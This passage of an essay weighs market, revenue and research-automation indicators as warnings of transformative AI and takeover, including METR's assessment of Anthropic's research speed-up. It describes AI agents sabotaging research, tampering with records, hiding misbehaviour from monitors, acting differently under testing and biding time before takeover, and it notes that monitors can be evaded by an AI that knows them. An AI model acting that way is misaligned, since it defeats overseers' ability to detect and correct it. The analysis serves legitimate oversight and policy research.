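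Share prices are even harder to interpret. A share with a steadily growing dividend is worth roughly that dividend divided by (r − g). If γ is 1, faster growth raises r and g equally, and the price stays the same. If γ is 2, a rise in growth from 2 to 10 percent cuts the price from 33 to 9 times the dividend. Extinction risk also lowers the price. Andrew Chen, an economist at the Federal Reserve, describes considering buying technology shares as partial insurance against losing his job to AI (Chen 2026). Other people may buy them for the same reason, so high share prices need not mean that investors are optimistic.

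### Bond yields around AI releases

If faster AI progress raises interest rates, bond yields should rise when a surprisingly good model comes out. *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2026) looked at US government bonds around 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which OpenAI, Google, Anthropic or xAI released a major model. Long-term yields fell, by an average of more than 0.1 percentage points at some maturities, and the drop lasted about six weeks.

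Andrews and Farboodi tested whether this was chance by repeatedly drawing random dates from the same years and measuring yields around them. In the window from 15 trading days before a release to 15 days after, the falls were statistically significant even after correcting for testing many bonds (p = 0.04). When they doubled the window, the corrected result was no longer significant (p = 0.13).

They then separated good news about AI progress from bad, using forecasts on the website Metaculus of when general AI will arrive. The forecast date moved earlier around 17 releases and later around 13. Yields fell significantly only around the 17 where it moved earlier. No single release explains the pattern, but it becomes statistically insignificant when certain sets of two or three are left out. GPT-4 came out four days after Silicon Valley Bank collapsed, which could have skewed the result, but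 the result holds without that date.

So the best direct test goes against the simple theory, or at least against the idea that investors expect AI to make them richer. In a model like the one above, with γ at 2, the average release lowered expected growth by 0.049 points a year, or lowered the yearly chance of an extreme outcome by 0.098 points. Over 30 releases, that would come to about 1.5 points of growth or 2.9 points of yearly risk. Investors would have had to start with at least a 2.9 percent yearly chance of an extreme outcome, which is hard to believe. Andrews and Farboodi themselves find the sizes surprising and look for other explanations:

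- AI may enrich people who own shares while the people who buy safe bonds expect to become poorer, and so save more.
- The gains may go to wealthy people, who save a large part of them.
- Faster growth may make the US government less likely to default. But the price of insurance against a US default showed no clear pattern around the releases, which counts against this.

AI can raise or lower interest rates in economic models. In the model in *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (Maresca, 2025), wealthier households will control more of the AI labor once it exists, so households compete to build wealth before then, which pushes one-year rates to between 10 and 16 percent. AI progress can lower rates in a 2026 paper by Maresca, which is the source of the first explanation in the list.

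The "extreme outcome" in these estimates could be extinction ("doom") or an abundance that gives everyone everything they want ("bliss"). *Pricing Transformative AI* (Andrews and Farboodi 2025), an earlier version of the study, shows that the two have identical effects on prices in its model, because an extra dollar would be useless after either one. The 2026 version can at least test whether changes in the odds of doom or bliss explain all of the price movements. An ordinary bond and an inflation-linked bond that pay out on the same day would both be worthless in either case, so a change in those odds should not affect the ratio of their prices. The ratio did change for longer-term bonds, so investors must also have revised their expectations about something more ordinary, possibly inflation.

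Other recent work on valuing extinction risk concerns policy more than markets. In *Import AI 459*, Clark reports a May 2026 speech by Andrew Leigh, an economist and Australian government minister. Leigh argued that a society that doubled both its GDP and its extinction risk would have made a much worse bargain than one would conclude from its national accounts. His argument is a good reason to estimate extinction risk, but investors' trades don't provide that estimate.

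### The bond market in 2026

Long-term rates rose sharply in 2026, and Stanford's Transformation Tracker counted real interest rates as mild evidence that AI was transforming the economy. At the end of March the 30-year real rate was 2.75 percent, the highest in 20 to 25 years. In the Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026), Halperin considered this within historical norms and saw no sign that investors expected 30 percent growth. By early October the nominal 10-year yield had reached 5.34 percent, its highest since 2002.

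Analysts disagreed about how much of the recent rise in long-term yields was due to AI. Strategists at the bank ING attributed about a fifth of it to AI, mostly through expectations of growth, according to The News International's *AI is quietly driving US Treasury yields higher* (2026). Phillips (2026), in *Why the surge in bond yields could be a positive*, cites a measure by which growth expectations in general were the main cause. Robertson (2026), in *AI-driven surge in bond yields could be next risk for markets*, points to heavy borrowing by AI companies and governments, which would raise rates whether or not the AI worked well.

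In early November AI shares fell because investors feared tighter rules on data centers, but long-term yields hardly moved. Brooks (2026), in *How the AI Sell-Off Reveals Fiscal Strain*, takes this as evidence that government deficits, not AI, had pushed yields up. But three weeks earlier, yields had fallen during what Yardeni called an AI scare, despite two bad inflation reports. A government that had decided in advance to treat rising real rates as a warning would have had one in 2026, but would not have known whether AI or deficits had caused the rise.

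### What investors cannot see

In their original essay, Chow and colleagues concluded that low long-term rates meant either that transformative AI was decades away or that investors were badly wrong. Investors could stay wrong for some time, because someone who expects rates to jump in 2032 may have to hold a losing bet until then and could run out of money first. For this reason, Halperin trusts market prices more over short periods, and they make him doubt the timeline in *AI 2027*. But he is more bullish about AI than the market, and has moved at least half of his research to the subject.

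Market prices can reflect information that is meant to be secret. In the 1950s the economist Armen Alchian used the share prices of metal producers to work out that lithium was probably an ingredient of the hydrogen bomb. His superiors made him destroy the paper. Halperin also cites research which found that before coups that the CIA secretly backed, shares rose in companies that stood to gain, presumably because somebody had leaked the plans.

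In both cases, though, somebody knew the secret and could trade on it, whereas nobody would know if a misaligned AI had deceived its own developers. Investors might notice that the company had made a breakthrough and bid up interest rates because they expected a boom. Halperin also grants that rates might not move if a few people secretly built powerful AI in a basement, or if robots built a separate economy in the desert that made few people richer. And if investors expected AI to take control but leave people alive and well fed, they would have no particular reason to stop saving.

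### AI revenue as a test of takeoff speed

In 2023 Christiano proposed using AI revenue to test views about takeoff. People who expect a slow takeoff think general AI systems will earn tens of trillions of dollars a year before growth becomes explosive. People who expect a fast takeoff think the systems will earn less by then, but rarely say how much less. Christiano therefore spread their prediction evenly, on a logarithmic scale, from $10 million to $10 trillion a year, so that each of the six factors of ten in that range gets a sixth of the probability.

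Each time AI revenue grows tenfold without explosive economic growth, it rules out one sixth of the probability in the fast-takeoff prediction. Two sixths have been ruled out by the time revenue reaches $1 billion. The chance of getting that far without explosive growth was therefore 2/3 under the fast-takeoff view, compared with certainty under the slow-takeoff view, so the evidence favors slow takeoff by a factor of 3/2.

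| AI's annual impact | Share of the fast-takeoff prediction ruled out | Factor in favor of slow takeoff | Chance of slow takeoff, starting from even odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | 2/6 | 3/2 | 60% |
| $10 billion | 3/6 | 2 | 67% |
| $100 billion | 4/6 | 3 | 75% |
| $1 trillion | 5/6 | 6 | 86% |

Christiano guessed that AI revenue would be around $1 billion in 2023 and on track for $10 billion within two or three years, if not sooner. It grew much faster. Benjamin Todd, in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026), counted $100 billion in annualized revenue for OpenAI and Anthropic alone by July 2026. By Christiano's test, that favors slow takeoff by a factor of three.

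The level of AI revenue is evidence for a slow takeoff, but its growth rate, if it lasted, would produce a fast one. Revenue that rises from $1 billion to $100 billion in about three years grows roughly 4.6-fold a year. In Christiano's simple model of an economy with human and AI output, takeoff is fast by the doubling test if AI output grows more than about 3.2-fold a year. Christiano expects the revenue growth rate not to last, for the reasons he gave about complementarity and limits on investment.

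### Byrnes's objection

Steven Byrnes replied that the test attributed to him a prediction he had not made. He expects a fast takeoff from a kind of AI that nobody has invented yet, and this implies nothing about how much language models will earn first. He compared his view to the law of conservation of energy, which can't be used to predict the half-life of tritium. Nobody would treat the law as assigning equal probability to every half-life, and then count the true value as evidence against it. He also thought the first few billion dollars of AI revenue were uninformative. The translation industry was supposedly worth $60 billion a year, and tourists were already using machine translation in the 1990s, so it had long been obvious that ordinary AI could earn $1 billion.

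Christiano answered that a claim about takeoff speed does imply limits on what earlier AI can do. If language models transformed the world before Byrnes's new kind of AI arrived, that would be a slow takeoff. So, he argued, Byrnes must expect their impact to stay below roughly $10 trillion a year. Christiano accepted that all the evidence against Byrnes might come between $1 trillion and $10 trillion, but asked what principle would let language models reach $1 trillion and not $10 trillion. The most realistic answer he could think of was that the new AI would arrive before their impact had time to grow that large.

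Byrnes seems right that he never predicted an even spread, and that $100 billion is weak evidence against him. But Christiano is right that Byrnes can't be indifferent to revenue forever. As Christiano acknowledged, no amount of revenue can count in favor of fast takeoff on this test. Even if the fast view is correct, revenue will keep counting against it until the takeoff begins.

Evidence that favors slow takeoff by a factor of three also does not necessarily favor growth before takeover by as much. The test measures how much AI earns before output explodes. It would still give a good score if an AI took control when the industry was earning $200 billion a year.

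### Cost, revenue and lead time

Christiano thought that companies' spending on AI might be a better measure than their revenue from it. Revenue counts AI services sold between firms but not those used within one. If a company uses its own AI to design its chips, no sale is recorded, but if it buys the same service from another firm, that firm records a sale. Revenue could also stay low while AI became very powerful if companies mostly used AI to build better AI. But as long as firms compete for computing power, they have to pay close to what they think it is worth.

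Capital spending by Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle rose from $155 billion in 2022 to $381 billion in 2025 and is forecast to reach about $755 billion in 2026, according to Wachter and Wachter. Some of that pays for warehouses and ordinary cloud services. If that part is about equal to total spending in 2022, about $600 billion of the 2026 spending is for AI, several times the combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic. But much of the AI spending pays for future capacity, so it partly reflects optimism, as share prices do.

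AI revenue should become informative a few years before GDP growth does. If it kept growing 4.6-fold a year, which is far from certain, it would reach about $460 billion in mid-2027, $2.2 trillion in 2028 and $10 trillion in 2029. Even if every dollar were extra output, AI would add less than half a percentage point to world growth in 2027 and less than two points in 2028. In 2029 it would add about six points, which would be obvious. Anyone who began tracking revenue when it reached $100 billion would have about three years' notice of the boom. That would be enough time to pass laws, provided that AI could not take over before its revenue reached trillions of dollars.

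Interest rates could in principle give decades of notice, but in practice only once investors were convinced. In the invented timeline at the start, a misaligned system secretly gains the upper hand a year after AI becomes able to do most office work, and the warning from growth figures comes two and a half years too late. If AI's new abilities convinced investors, rates would jump within weeks, almost a year before the system gained the upper hand. A government could infer from the jump that something enormous was coming, but most people would assume it was prosperity.

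Neither signal would help much against the AI that Byrnes fears, which has no customers and needs little computing power until shortly before it is superintelligent. Revenue would also fail to reveal a company that kept its best models for its own research, though its spending might reveal it. If a company's computing costs kept rising while its sales fell, it might be failing, or it might have found a more valuable use for its computers than renting them out. Outsiders would have to ask how the company was using its computers to tell which was true.

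## Measuring the automation of AI research inside companies

How a company uses its computers is one of several signs of how far AI has taken over AI research. Many people who worry about an AI takeover would rather watch these signs than the economy, because research should speed up first. If AI makes a company's researchers much faster, its next model arrives sooner, but customers still have to buy that model and reorganize around it before they can produce more. The latest figures fit this order. US productivity growth was still ordinary in the year to the third quarter of 2026. In roughly the same year, Anthropic improved its models about twice as fast as before, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). People disagree about whether such a speed-up would lead to further speed-ups, but even a temporary one would leave less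 time to respond to danger.

### What a company could count

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposed 14 metrics. Some track how much of the research AI does and how fast AI improves. Others track the "oversight gap", the difference between how much checking the research needs and how much it gets.

One metric is the capital share of research spending, meaning the share spent on computing. A company that spends $9 billion on computing and $1 billion on researchers has a capital share of 90 percent. The share should rise if the company gives AI the work it would once have hired people to do. But it would also rise, to about 95 percent, if the company doubled its spending on computing and automated nothing. The share could also fall as automation advanced. Chan, Padarath and colleagues expect human researchers to become more valuable before full automation,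 because AI makes them more productive. If the company had to triple their pay to keep them, the capital share would drop from 90 to 75 percent. The labor share of a whole economy can mislead in the same way, by rising before it collapses.

To measure how researchers spend their time, software would sort their on-screen work into categories such as writing code, designing experiments, directing AI and reviewing its work. A shift toward directing and reviewing would be strong evidence that AI was taking over the research, though a change in company priorities could also cause it. Time spent on review is a poor measure of how well people are checking the work. If a team makes 100 code changes a week and reviews each for 30 minutes, it spends 50 hours on review. If AI then raises the number of changes to 800 and the team doubles its review time to 100 hours, the data would show a large increase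 in oversight, even though the time spent on each change had fallen to seven and a half minutes.

The metric most directly related to AI takeover is the number and severity of subversion incidents. These are cases in which AI doing real research tries to sabotage an experiment, hide a flaw in production code or manipulate a test result, whether or not it succeeds. The company would record how it discovered the attempt, how much damage the attempt did or could have done, and whether the AI seemed to be pursuing a goal or had just misunderstood its instructions. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face and tried to tamper with the records would presumably count.

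More incidents would mean that the research needs more oversight, but a company can count only the incidents it catches. If AI causes 1,000 incidents in a year and monitors catch 5 percent, the company reports 50. If the next year brings half as many incidents and better monitors catch 20 percent, it reports 100, so the safer year looks worse. If the AI causes 2,000 incidents but has learned to hide all but 1 percent, the company reports 20. METR and Redwood Research, a safety research group, found vulnerabilities in the system OpenAI uses to monitor its internal agents, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

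The table gives six more of the metrics.

| What a company would report | What a change might mean | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| AI's part in major decisions, such as starting a training run | If it grows, AI is doing more of the research and its mistakes cost more | Staff may understate AI's role, and the decisions may be bad ones |
| Share of AI's work that has defects | If it rises, checking is not keeping up | Reviewers may be better at spotting human errors than AI errors |
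| How the company divides its computing | If more goes to running AI internally, AI may be doing more research | Internal use can include ordinary office work |
| Computing needed to reach a fixed test score | If it falls faster, research is speeding up | It gives no information about the best score AI can reach |
| Number of researchers | If it falls, AI may be replacing them, and fewer people are left to check | It may keep rising until automation is nearly complete |
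| Actions AI may take without approval | If the list grows, people have handed over more control | Staff may not follow the written rules |

Several of these measures are more informative together. For example, if AI played a growing part in major decisions while its work contained more and more defects, that would be a good reason for alarm even if neither figure was extreme.

### Regular scores and unreviewed code

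Cotra suggested a shorter list in the 80,000 Hours interview. Companies would report, on a fixed calendar, the best benchmark scores reached by any of their internal models. Companies usually publish scores when they release a model, so they can hold a much stronger one for months without outsiders knowing. Someone looking only at Anthropic's public models could argue that progress jumped once, with Claude Mythos, and otherwise kept its old pace. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) uses the scores of internal models to rule out that reading. Adding the most recent of these scores raises the estimated speed-up from about 1.7 to about 1.9 times.

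Cotra would also have companies report the share of code changes that AI both writes and reviews. Human review limits how fast the work can go, as Demirer and colleagues found for software in general, but it also gives people a chance to notice that something is wrong. Cotra argues that companies must either check everything and slow themselves down, or stop checking and give AI the power to take over. The share of code that no person has looked at would show roughly how far a company had moved towards no longer checking. This measure would need some adjustment for the importance of each change, since a company could reach a high share by leaving only minor changes, such as spelling corrections, to AI.

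A third proposal is to run trials that randomly assign who may use AI. METR ran one with software developers, and AI slowed them down. Cotra did not expect that result to last, but valued it as a check on benchmarks. Trials get harder to run as AI improves, because developers withhold tasks they don't want to do without AI, and AI probably helps most with those tasks.

Cotra's list also includes forecasting panels such as the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which repeatedly asks experts about AI. A panel can show whether AI is advancing faster than informed people expected, but its members can't forecast well if they haven't seen the relevant evidence. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes how many forecasters changed their timelines after METR's report on Anthropic.

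In 2025, Steve Newman, who writes about AI, listed signs that would distinguish short timelines from long ones. His list relied more on things outsiders could see without a company's permission, such as whether AI was moving beyond mathematics and coding and whether people were using it for substantial real work. But these signs would not reveal a system that a company kept for its own research.

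Cotra warns that an observed rise in researchers' productivity is one of the clearest signals, but also a very late one. By the time a company can show that AI has made its research much faster, AI is already doing a good deal of the research. METR's assessment of Anthropic found something close to this signal.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR's team, equivalent to about two and a half people working full time, spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, from August 12 to October 29, 2026. They interviewed about 15 employees and saw data on training, computing, staffing and the scores of unreleased models. No AI company had shown METR this much about its research before. However, Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or to the unreleased models themselves.

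METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3. The main public evidence is an index that Anthropic calculates from benchmark scores. Since October 2025, the index has grown 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

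That interval leaves out some of the uncertainty. Other reasonable ways of analyzing the benchmarks gave speed-ups from 1.1, which is almost none, to 2.9, which would mean Anthropic was making nearly three years of progress in one. Including other companies' models gave a lower figure of 1.4. Bot Mutiny reports two explanations that METR offered for this lower figure. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the speed-up, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models are.

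Benchmarks are also running out of hard questions. METR measures the longest software task that a model can complete half the time, based on how long the task would take a person. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, reports that Claude Opus 4.6 scored about 12 hours, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. That interval spans about 3.6 doublings. Scores had been doubling a little less than twice a year, so it covers about two years of progress. A test that imprecise can't show whether progress doubled in the past year. Anthropic's benchmarks are increasingly saturated too, and they consist mostly of tasks with clear answers. A company could be getting much faster at such tasks and only slightly faster at deciding what to research.

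METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause of the speed-up, and guessed that AI's help accounted for about 80 percent of the increase in the pace of progress by the time of the report. If Anthropic's pace rose from 1 to 1.9, AI contributed about 0.7 of the extra 0.9, and the pace would have reached about 1.2 without it. METR thinks other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. It also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without people, though Anthropic's researchers saw signs that it soon might.

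### From twice the progress to ten times the labor

Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that if AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must be making researchers much more than twice as fast. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment.

Models improve because of better software and because of more computing power for training. Suppose software used to supply 0.6 of each unit of progress and computing 0.4. If total progress doubles and computing still supplies 0.4, software must supply 1.6, so it has to improve about 2.7 times as fast as before. Software research itself needs both labor and computers for experiments. If the two matter equally, and the computers are no more plentiful than they would have been anyway, then

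speed-up in software progress = √(speed-up in labor)

and a software speed-up of 2.7 requires about seven times as much effective labor. Cotra raises the estimate to about 10, because faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner. Anthropic's staff informally report a figure of about 12.

The match may be partly luck. METR's figure for total progress is only 1.4 times as fast when other companies' models are included, and with that figure the same steps would give a labor speed-up of less than three, before allowing for ideas getting harder to find. Staff reports are also a weak check. In May, METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report that relied partly on a staff survey. It criticized the survey's sample size, questions and framing, and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion about risk. Yet surveys are among the best evidence about systems that the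 public can't use, according to Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, which criticizes Anthropic for releasing almost no details of the survey behind its apparent claim of a fourfold gain.

Code output is easier to count but harder to interpret. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that its engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025. Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, considers the case where each piece of code still requires the same amount of other work. If engineers used to spend half their time coding, even instant code could only double the amount they shipped. An eightfold rise therefore suggests that AI also helps with the rest of the job, or that engineers now produce a lot of code they would not previously have bothered to write. The second explanation is plausible, since Demirer and colleagues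 found that AI increased the amount of code far more than the number of releases.

### A threshold met on expectation

Anthropic's safety policy includes a threshold for the automation of research, which the company can meet in two ways. One is to have a model that could replace all its researchers and engineers at a competitive cost. The other is for capabilities to advance twice as fast as they would have without much help from AI. Automation must plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to lead to still greater acceleration. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, points out that the doubling counts whether Anthropic observes it or expects it.

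In a public risk report in August, Anthropic put its acceleration at less than a factor of two. METR had also read a private version. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's central estimate in that version was just below two, and that the company thought it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated that one of the private indicators implied 1.97. The public statement was consistent with that figure, but a reader could easily have assumed a much lower one, such as 1.3.

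METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) criticizes the public version of that report for understating the acceleration. METR thought it plausible that Anthropic had crossed the threshold by July 15, but most of the relevant researchers at both organizations leaned toward thinking it had not. METR agreed with Anthropic that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe.

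Anthropic made its next statements in a prospectus, which a company files before selling shares to the public. On October 26 it warned investors that it might not identify a significant acceleration until afterward. A week later it added that it had already recognized one such acceleration late, and that it might "imminently" meet the threshold. On November 10 it announced that it had met the threshold, basing this on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress "rather than on what we have observed from current models". Zinner found no separate announcement on the company's website.

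Relying on expectations is sensible for a warning threshold. Anthropic acknowledges that much of its evidence comes from lagging indicators. A benchmark trend shows faster research only after the research has produced new models. METR measured a speed-up that began around October 2025 and published its estimate 13 months later, although Anthropic had released lower estimates in the meantime. If Anthropic had waited for conclusive data, the research that its decision was supposed to govern might already have happened.

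But outsiders can't check an expectation they haven't seen. The prospectus doesn't specify which future models Anthropic means, how much acceleration it expects or when, and Anthropic removed forecasts for future models from METR's report. A company could use the same flexibility to delay an announcement.

A threshold also gives useful warning only if crossing it leads to action. Anthropic's policy calls for recording critical development work, using AI to look for suspicious behavior by people and AI systems, and publishing risk reports with outside review. The policy also recommends more demanding measures for the whole industry, but Anthropic does not commit to following them unilaterally. When Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold, it was still working out the implications.

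### Who should see the figures

Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks. The company said this information could speed up other developers. That is a serious argument, because a report that helped competitors do research faster would increase the risk it was meant to measure.

But the public now has to rely heavily on METR's judgment. METR was free to share its main conclusions and to disclose that Anthropic had removed important evidence. It took no payment apart from free use of Anthropic's models for the work. One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work. METR notes that criticizing a company's redactions could affect its future access. None of this suggests that the estimate is wrong, but when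 the public relies on a single evaluator, it can lose its source of warning if the company doesn't invite that evaluator back.

Chan, Padarath and colleagues recommend that governments set up confidential reporting, possibly as industry-wide totals. They think it would suit capital share, computing use, AI's part in major decisions and subversion incidents. The case for confidentiality is especially strong for incidents, because a company that looks hard for sabotage and publishes what it finds will seem more dangerous than one that never looks.

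Industry totals would be less useful for the other figures. If research at one of four equally large companies became three times as fast and the other three stayed the same, the average speed-up would be only 1.5. A takeover could begin at the faster company, and nobody could tell from the average how fast its research had become. A government would therefore need each company's own figures, even if it published only the total. Mowshowitz supports a proposal that the US Congress subpoena Anthropic for METR's full report.

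Publishing a company's best internal scores and the share of its code that nobody has reviewed would give rivals little help, because these figures would show its progress but not its methods. Methods and forecasts are more sensitive and better suited to confidential reporting.

### Fast research and misaligned AI

The estimates of Anthropic's speed would be the same whether its AI was loyal or secretly working against it. METR judged, without contradiction, that the July models might have crossed the acceleration threshold and that they posed little risk of catastrophe. Speed mainly affects how much time people have to prepare. If a better method for detecting deception takes 18 months to develop and AI is advancing at twice its old pace, AI will make three years' worth of progress at the old rate before the method is ready.

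AI could speed up safety research as well, so Chan, Padarath and colleagues want companies to compare the gains of their safety teams with those of other teams. They suspect that safety will be harder to accelerate because it is harder to measure, particularly if AI systems hide their misbehavior. METR had planned to check how Anthropic divided its computing between safety and capabilities, which would have helped with this comparison. Anthropic dropped the check partway through, before METR had reached any conclusion.

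Companies can also test for misalignment directly, but models increasingly recognize when someone is testing them and may behave better as a result. Counts of subversion incidents avoid that problem because they come from real work. But if a misaligned AI bided its time, as in Yudkowsky's scenario, its developers would see fast research and hardly any incidents, just as they would if the AI were trustworthy.

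One of the proposed metrics could help tell these cases apart. Testers would instruct an AI to sabotage research in a sealed copy of the company's systems and record how often the monitors caught it. If monitors catch 5 percent of attempts, an AI that makes ten attempts has about a 60 percent chance of never being caught. If they catch half, its chance is about one in a thousand, so a year without incidents is much more reassuring. This assumes that a misaligned AI's attempts would resemble those in the test, but an AI that knew the monitors well might make only attempts they would miss.

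## What explosive growth would and would not reveal about takeover risk

*Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (Davidson 2021) defines explosive growth as growth above 30 percent a year. Growth that fast would settle many arguments about how useful AI is but very few about whether it is safe, because loyal and disloyal AI could both speed up a company's research and make an economy boom.

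### What a long boom would show

Erdil and Besiroglu calculate how much partial automation could raise output. They assume that AI can do some tasks in practically unlimited amounts, so all other resources move to the remaining tasks. Automation then multiplies output by

f^((1 − ρ) ÷ ρ), with ρ = (σ − 1) ÷ σ

where f is the fraction of tasks AI can't do cheaply and σ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks. If σ is 0.5, the multiple is 1 ÷ f², so output rises 100-fold when AI can do all but a tenth of tasks.

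One can also estimate how much automation a boom would require. With σ at 0.5, a single year of 30 percent growth requires AI to take over only about 12 percent of tasks. Ten such years multiply output by 13.8, which requires AI to take over about 73 percent. That figure is 58 percent if σ is two thirds and 83 percent if it is one third. Other kinds of technological progress would lower these numbers, and the limits of real AI would raise them. A decade of 30 percent growth would therefore be strong evidence that AI was doing much of the world's work, using a very large stock of computers and machines.

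Such growth would probably also come late. Erdil and Besiroglu find that when tasks are complements, steady automation produces slow growth at first and very fast growth at the end, because the remaining tasks limit output until they are automated too. In a simple version, AI automates 2 percent of tasks every year for 50 years, each automated task becomes 100 times as productive, and σ is 0.5. Automation adds 3.7 percent to output in the first year, about 7 percent midway through and 39 percent in the last year. Growth exceeds 30 percent only in the final two years, after AI has automated 96 percent of tasks. By then AI might be close to being able to keep itself running without people.

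A boom would be some evidence about alignment, because AI that people can't trust is less useful. If language models keep inventing references, for example, someone has to check their work. Erdil and Besiroglu consider a case in which such problems leave people doing a quarter of all tasks and σ is one third. Even unlimited AI would then raise output only eightfold, or about 11 percent a year if the rise took 20 years. Faster growth than that would suggest that companies had found AI reliable enough to use without supervision.

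But an AI that was hiding its goals would also seem reliable. The chances in this table are invented.

| Kind of AI | Chance before a boom | Chance that it produces a boom | Chance after a boom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aligned | 50% | 50% | 66% |
| Visibly unreliable | 30% | 10% | 8% |
| Misaligned and hiding it | 20% | 50% | 26% |

The boom makes both aligned AI and hidden misalignment more likely, but aligned AI remains two and a half times as likely as hidden misalignment. Someone who expects a misaligned AI to kill everyone before any boom would lower the 50 percent in the last row, and could take some comfort from fast growth. That comfort would be misplaced if the AI had already taken control and was letting the economy run, as it does for a while in *AI 2027*.

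Growth models can't show whether AI is likely to take over if they assume it is aligned. RAND, a policy research organization, simulated the US economy to 2045 and found that it would grow 3.8 percentage points a year faster with autonomous AI agents than with AI used only as a tool. The simulation assumes that people have solved alignment in the world with agents, so the faster growth is a reason to want such agents but not evidence that they would be safe.

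### A slowdown with 85 percent growth

Kokotajlo's own team, the AI Futures Project, has also described a much more careful world with explosive growth. *AI 2040: Plan A* is a recommendation, whereas *AI 2027* was a forecast. In this scenario, the United States and China agree to prevent an intelligence explosion, and superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030. Rodriguez and Cox (2026) summarize an interview in which Kokotajlo gives the plan's four principles: buy time, make AI research fully transparent, spread AI widely, and keep the whole process reversible. In the mid-2030s, once AI matches top human experts, the countries stop making it more capable and use the time to work on alignment.

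In the scenario, governments keep using AI but limit computing power so that output doubles no more than once a year. US growth reaches about 85 percent a year by 2032–33, and world output grows about 200-fold during the 2030s, an average of 70 percent a year. "We're not exactly de-growthers," Kokotajlo told Semafor. By 2036–37 only 8 percent of Americans have jobs, and the rest live comfortably on a state dividend.

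Growth reaches roughly 95 percent in *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI kills nearly everyone. Nobody could tell that scenario from Plan A by its growth rate. Plan A is safer because inspectors can check data centers, companies publish their research, and no government or company has AI far ahead of everyone else's. Even so, Kokotajlo gives Plan A about a 15 percent chance of ending in total catastrophe.

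The boom might add to the danger. If the agreement collapsed after several years, countries would race toward superintelligence with ten or perhaps 100 times as much computing power as they had at the start, so AI would improve faster. In that case, the plan calls for destroying the data centers built since the agreement. *Plan A by AI 2040*, a mostly favorable review, doubts that speed matters so much, because people would also have learned more about alignment by then. The reviewer may be right, but the safety of the extra computing power would then depend on how well alignment research had gone, which GDP does not measure.

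The reviewer also expects growth of only 30 to 60 percent a year, under weaker restrictions than the plan's. Ranking the two forecasts by growth alone would make the more tightly controlled world look more dangerous.

Faster growth could sometimes accompany lower risk. Kokotajlo says it would be much better if AI companies automated other people's jobs first and their own last. As a step toward that, he suggests requiring companies to use 80 percent of their computing power to serve customers and only 20 percent for research. This rule would probably raise output in the short run while slowing the development of dangerous AI. So a boom that began while AI research was still slow would be more reassuring than the same boom after companies had automated that research.

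### Abilities and effects

Davidson's *Takeoff speeds report* distinguishes two common meanings of takeoff. A capabilities takeoff is the rise in what AI can do as it approaches and passes human intelligence. An impact takeoff is the rise in AI's effects, starting when it adds perhaps $5 trillion a year to world output and ending when it makes growth about ten times faster. A fast capabilities takeoff makes a fast impact takeoff more likely, but either can be faster than the other.

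AI capabilities could take off in a year and their impact in 40 years if regulation or safety concerns keep advanced AI out of most industries and people remove these barriers over several decades. Impact could also take off faster than capabilities, because more advanced AI may need less time to deploy. In Davidson's extreme case, as in Yudkowsky's scenario, regulation keeps growth normal until a misaligned AI suddenly takes power, so the impact takeoff is almost instantaneous.

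Physical equipment can also limit how much AI capabilities raise GDP. In Davidson's growth model, unlimited AI thinking would raise GDP only about fourfold if machinery and technology stayed the same, because thinking can't replace physical inputs such as the bricks in a house. Spread over 20 years, that would be growth of only 7 percent a year. In reality, machinery and technology would improve, but the calculation shows that GDP can greatly understate an increase in intelligence.

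Davidson still reports GDP measures because output tends to correlate with military power and technological progress. One of these measures starts when world growth reaches 5 percent a year. Growth can pass that mark without advanced AI, as it did in 2021 during the recovery from the pandemic, so Davidson would exclude recoveries from wars and disasters. A five-year average above 5 percent, which last occurred in 1974, would be harder to dismiss.

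*Extreme GDP growth is a bad operating definition of "slow takeoff"*, a short online post, raises the more hopeful possibility that people could have years of help from powerful AI tools while GDP barely moved. Governments might keep strong AI out of housing and medicine, but the author doubts that the same forces would keep it out of safety research. The author also asks which statistic would have shown computers replacing typists. A count of typists would have, which suggests that narrow measures can reveal changes that GDP hides.

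### What ordinary growth would show

The absence of a boom is reassuring only to the extent that dangerous AI would have caused one. Suppose someone thinks there is a 20 percent chance that AI will be able to take over within three years. If it will, and explosive growth would come before takeover, there is a 40 percent chance that this year's growth still looks normal. If takeover would come first, the chance of a normal year is 95 percent. If AI will not be able to take over within three years, it is 98 percent. All these numbers are invented. The table shows how much one normal year should reassure this person.

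| How the 20 percent divides | Chance of near danger after a normal year |
|---|---|
| All growth first | 9% |
| Two thirds growth first, one third takeover first | 13% |
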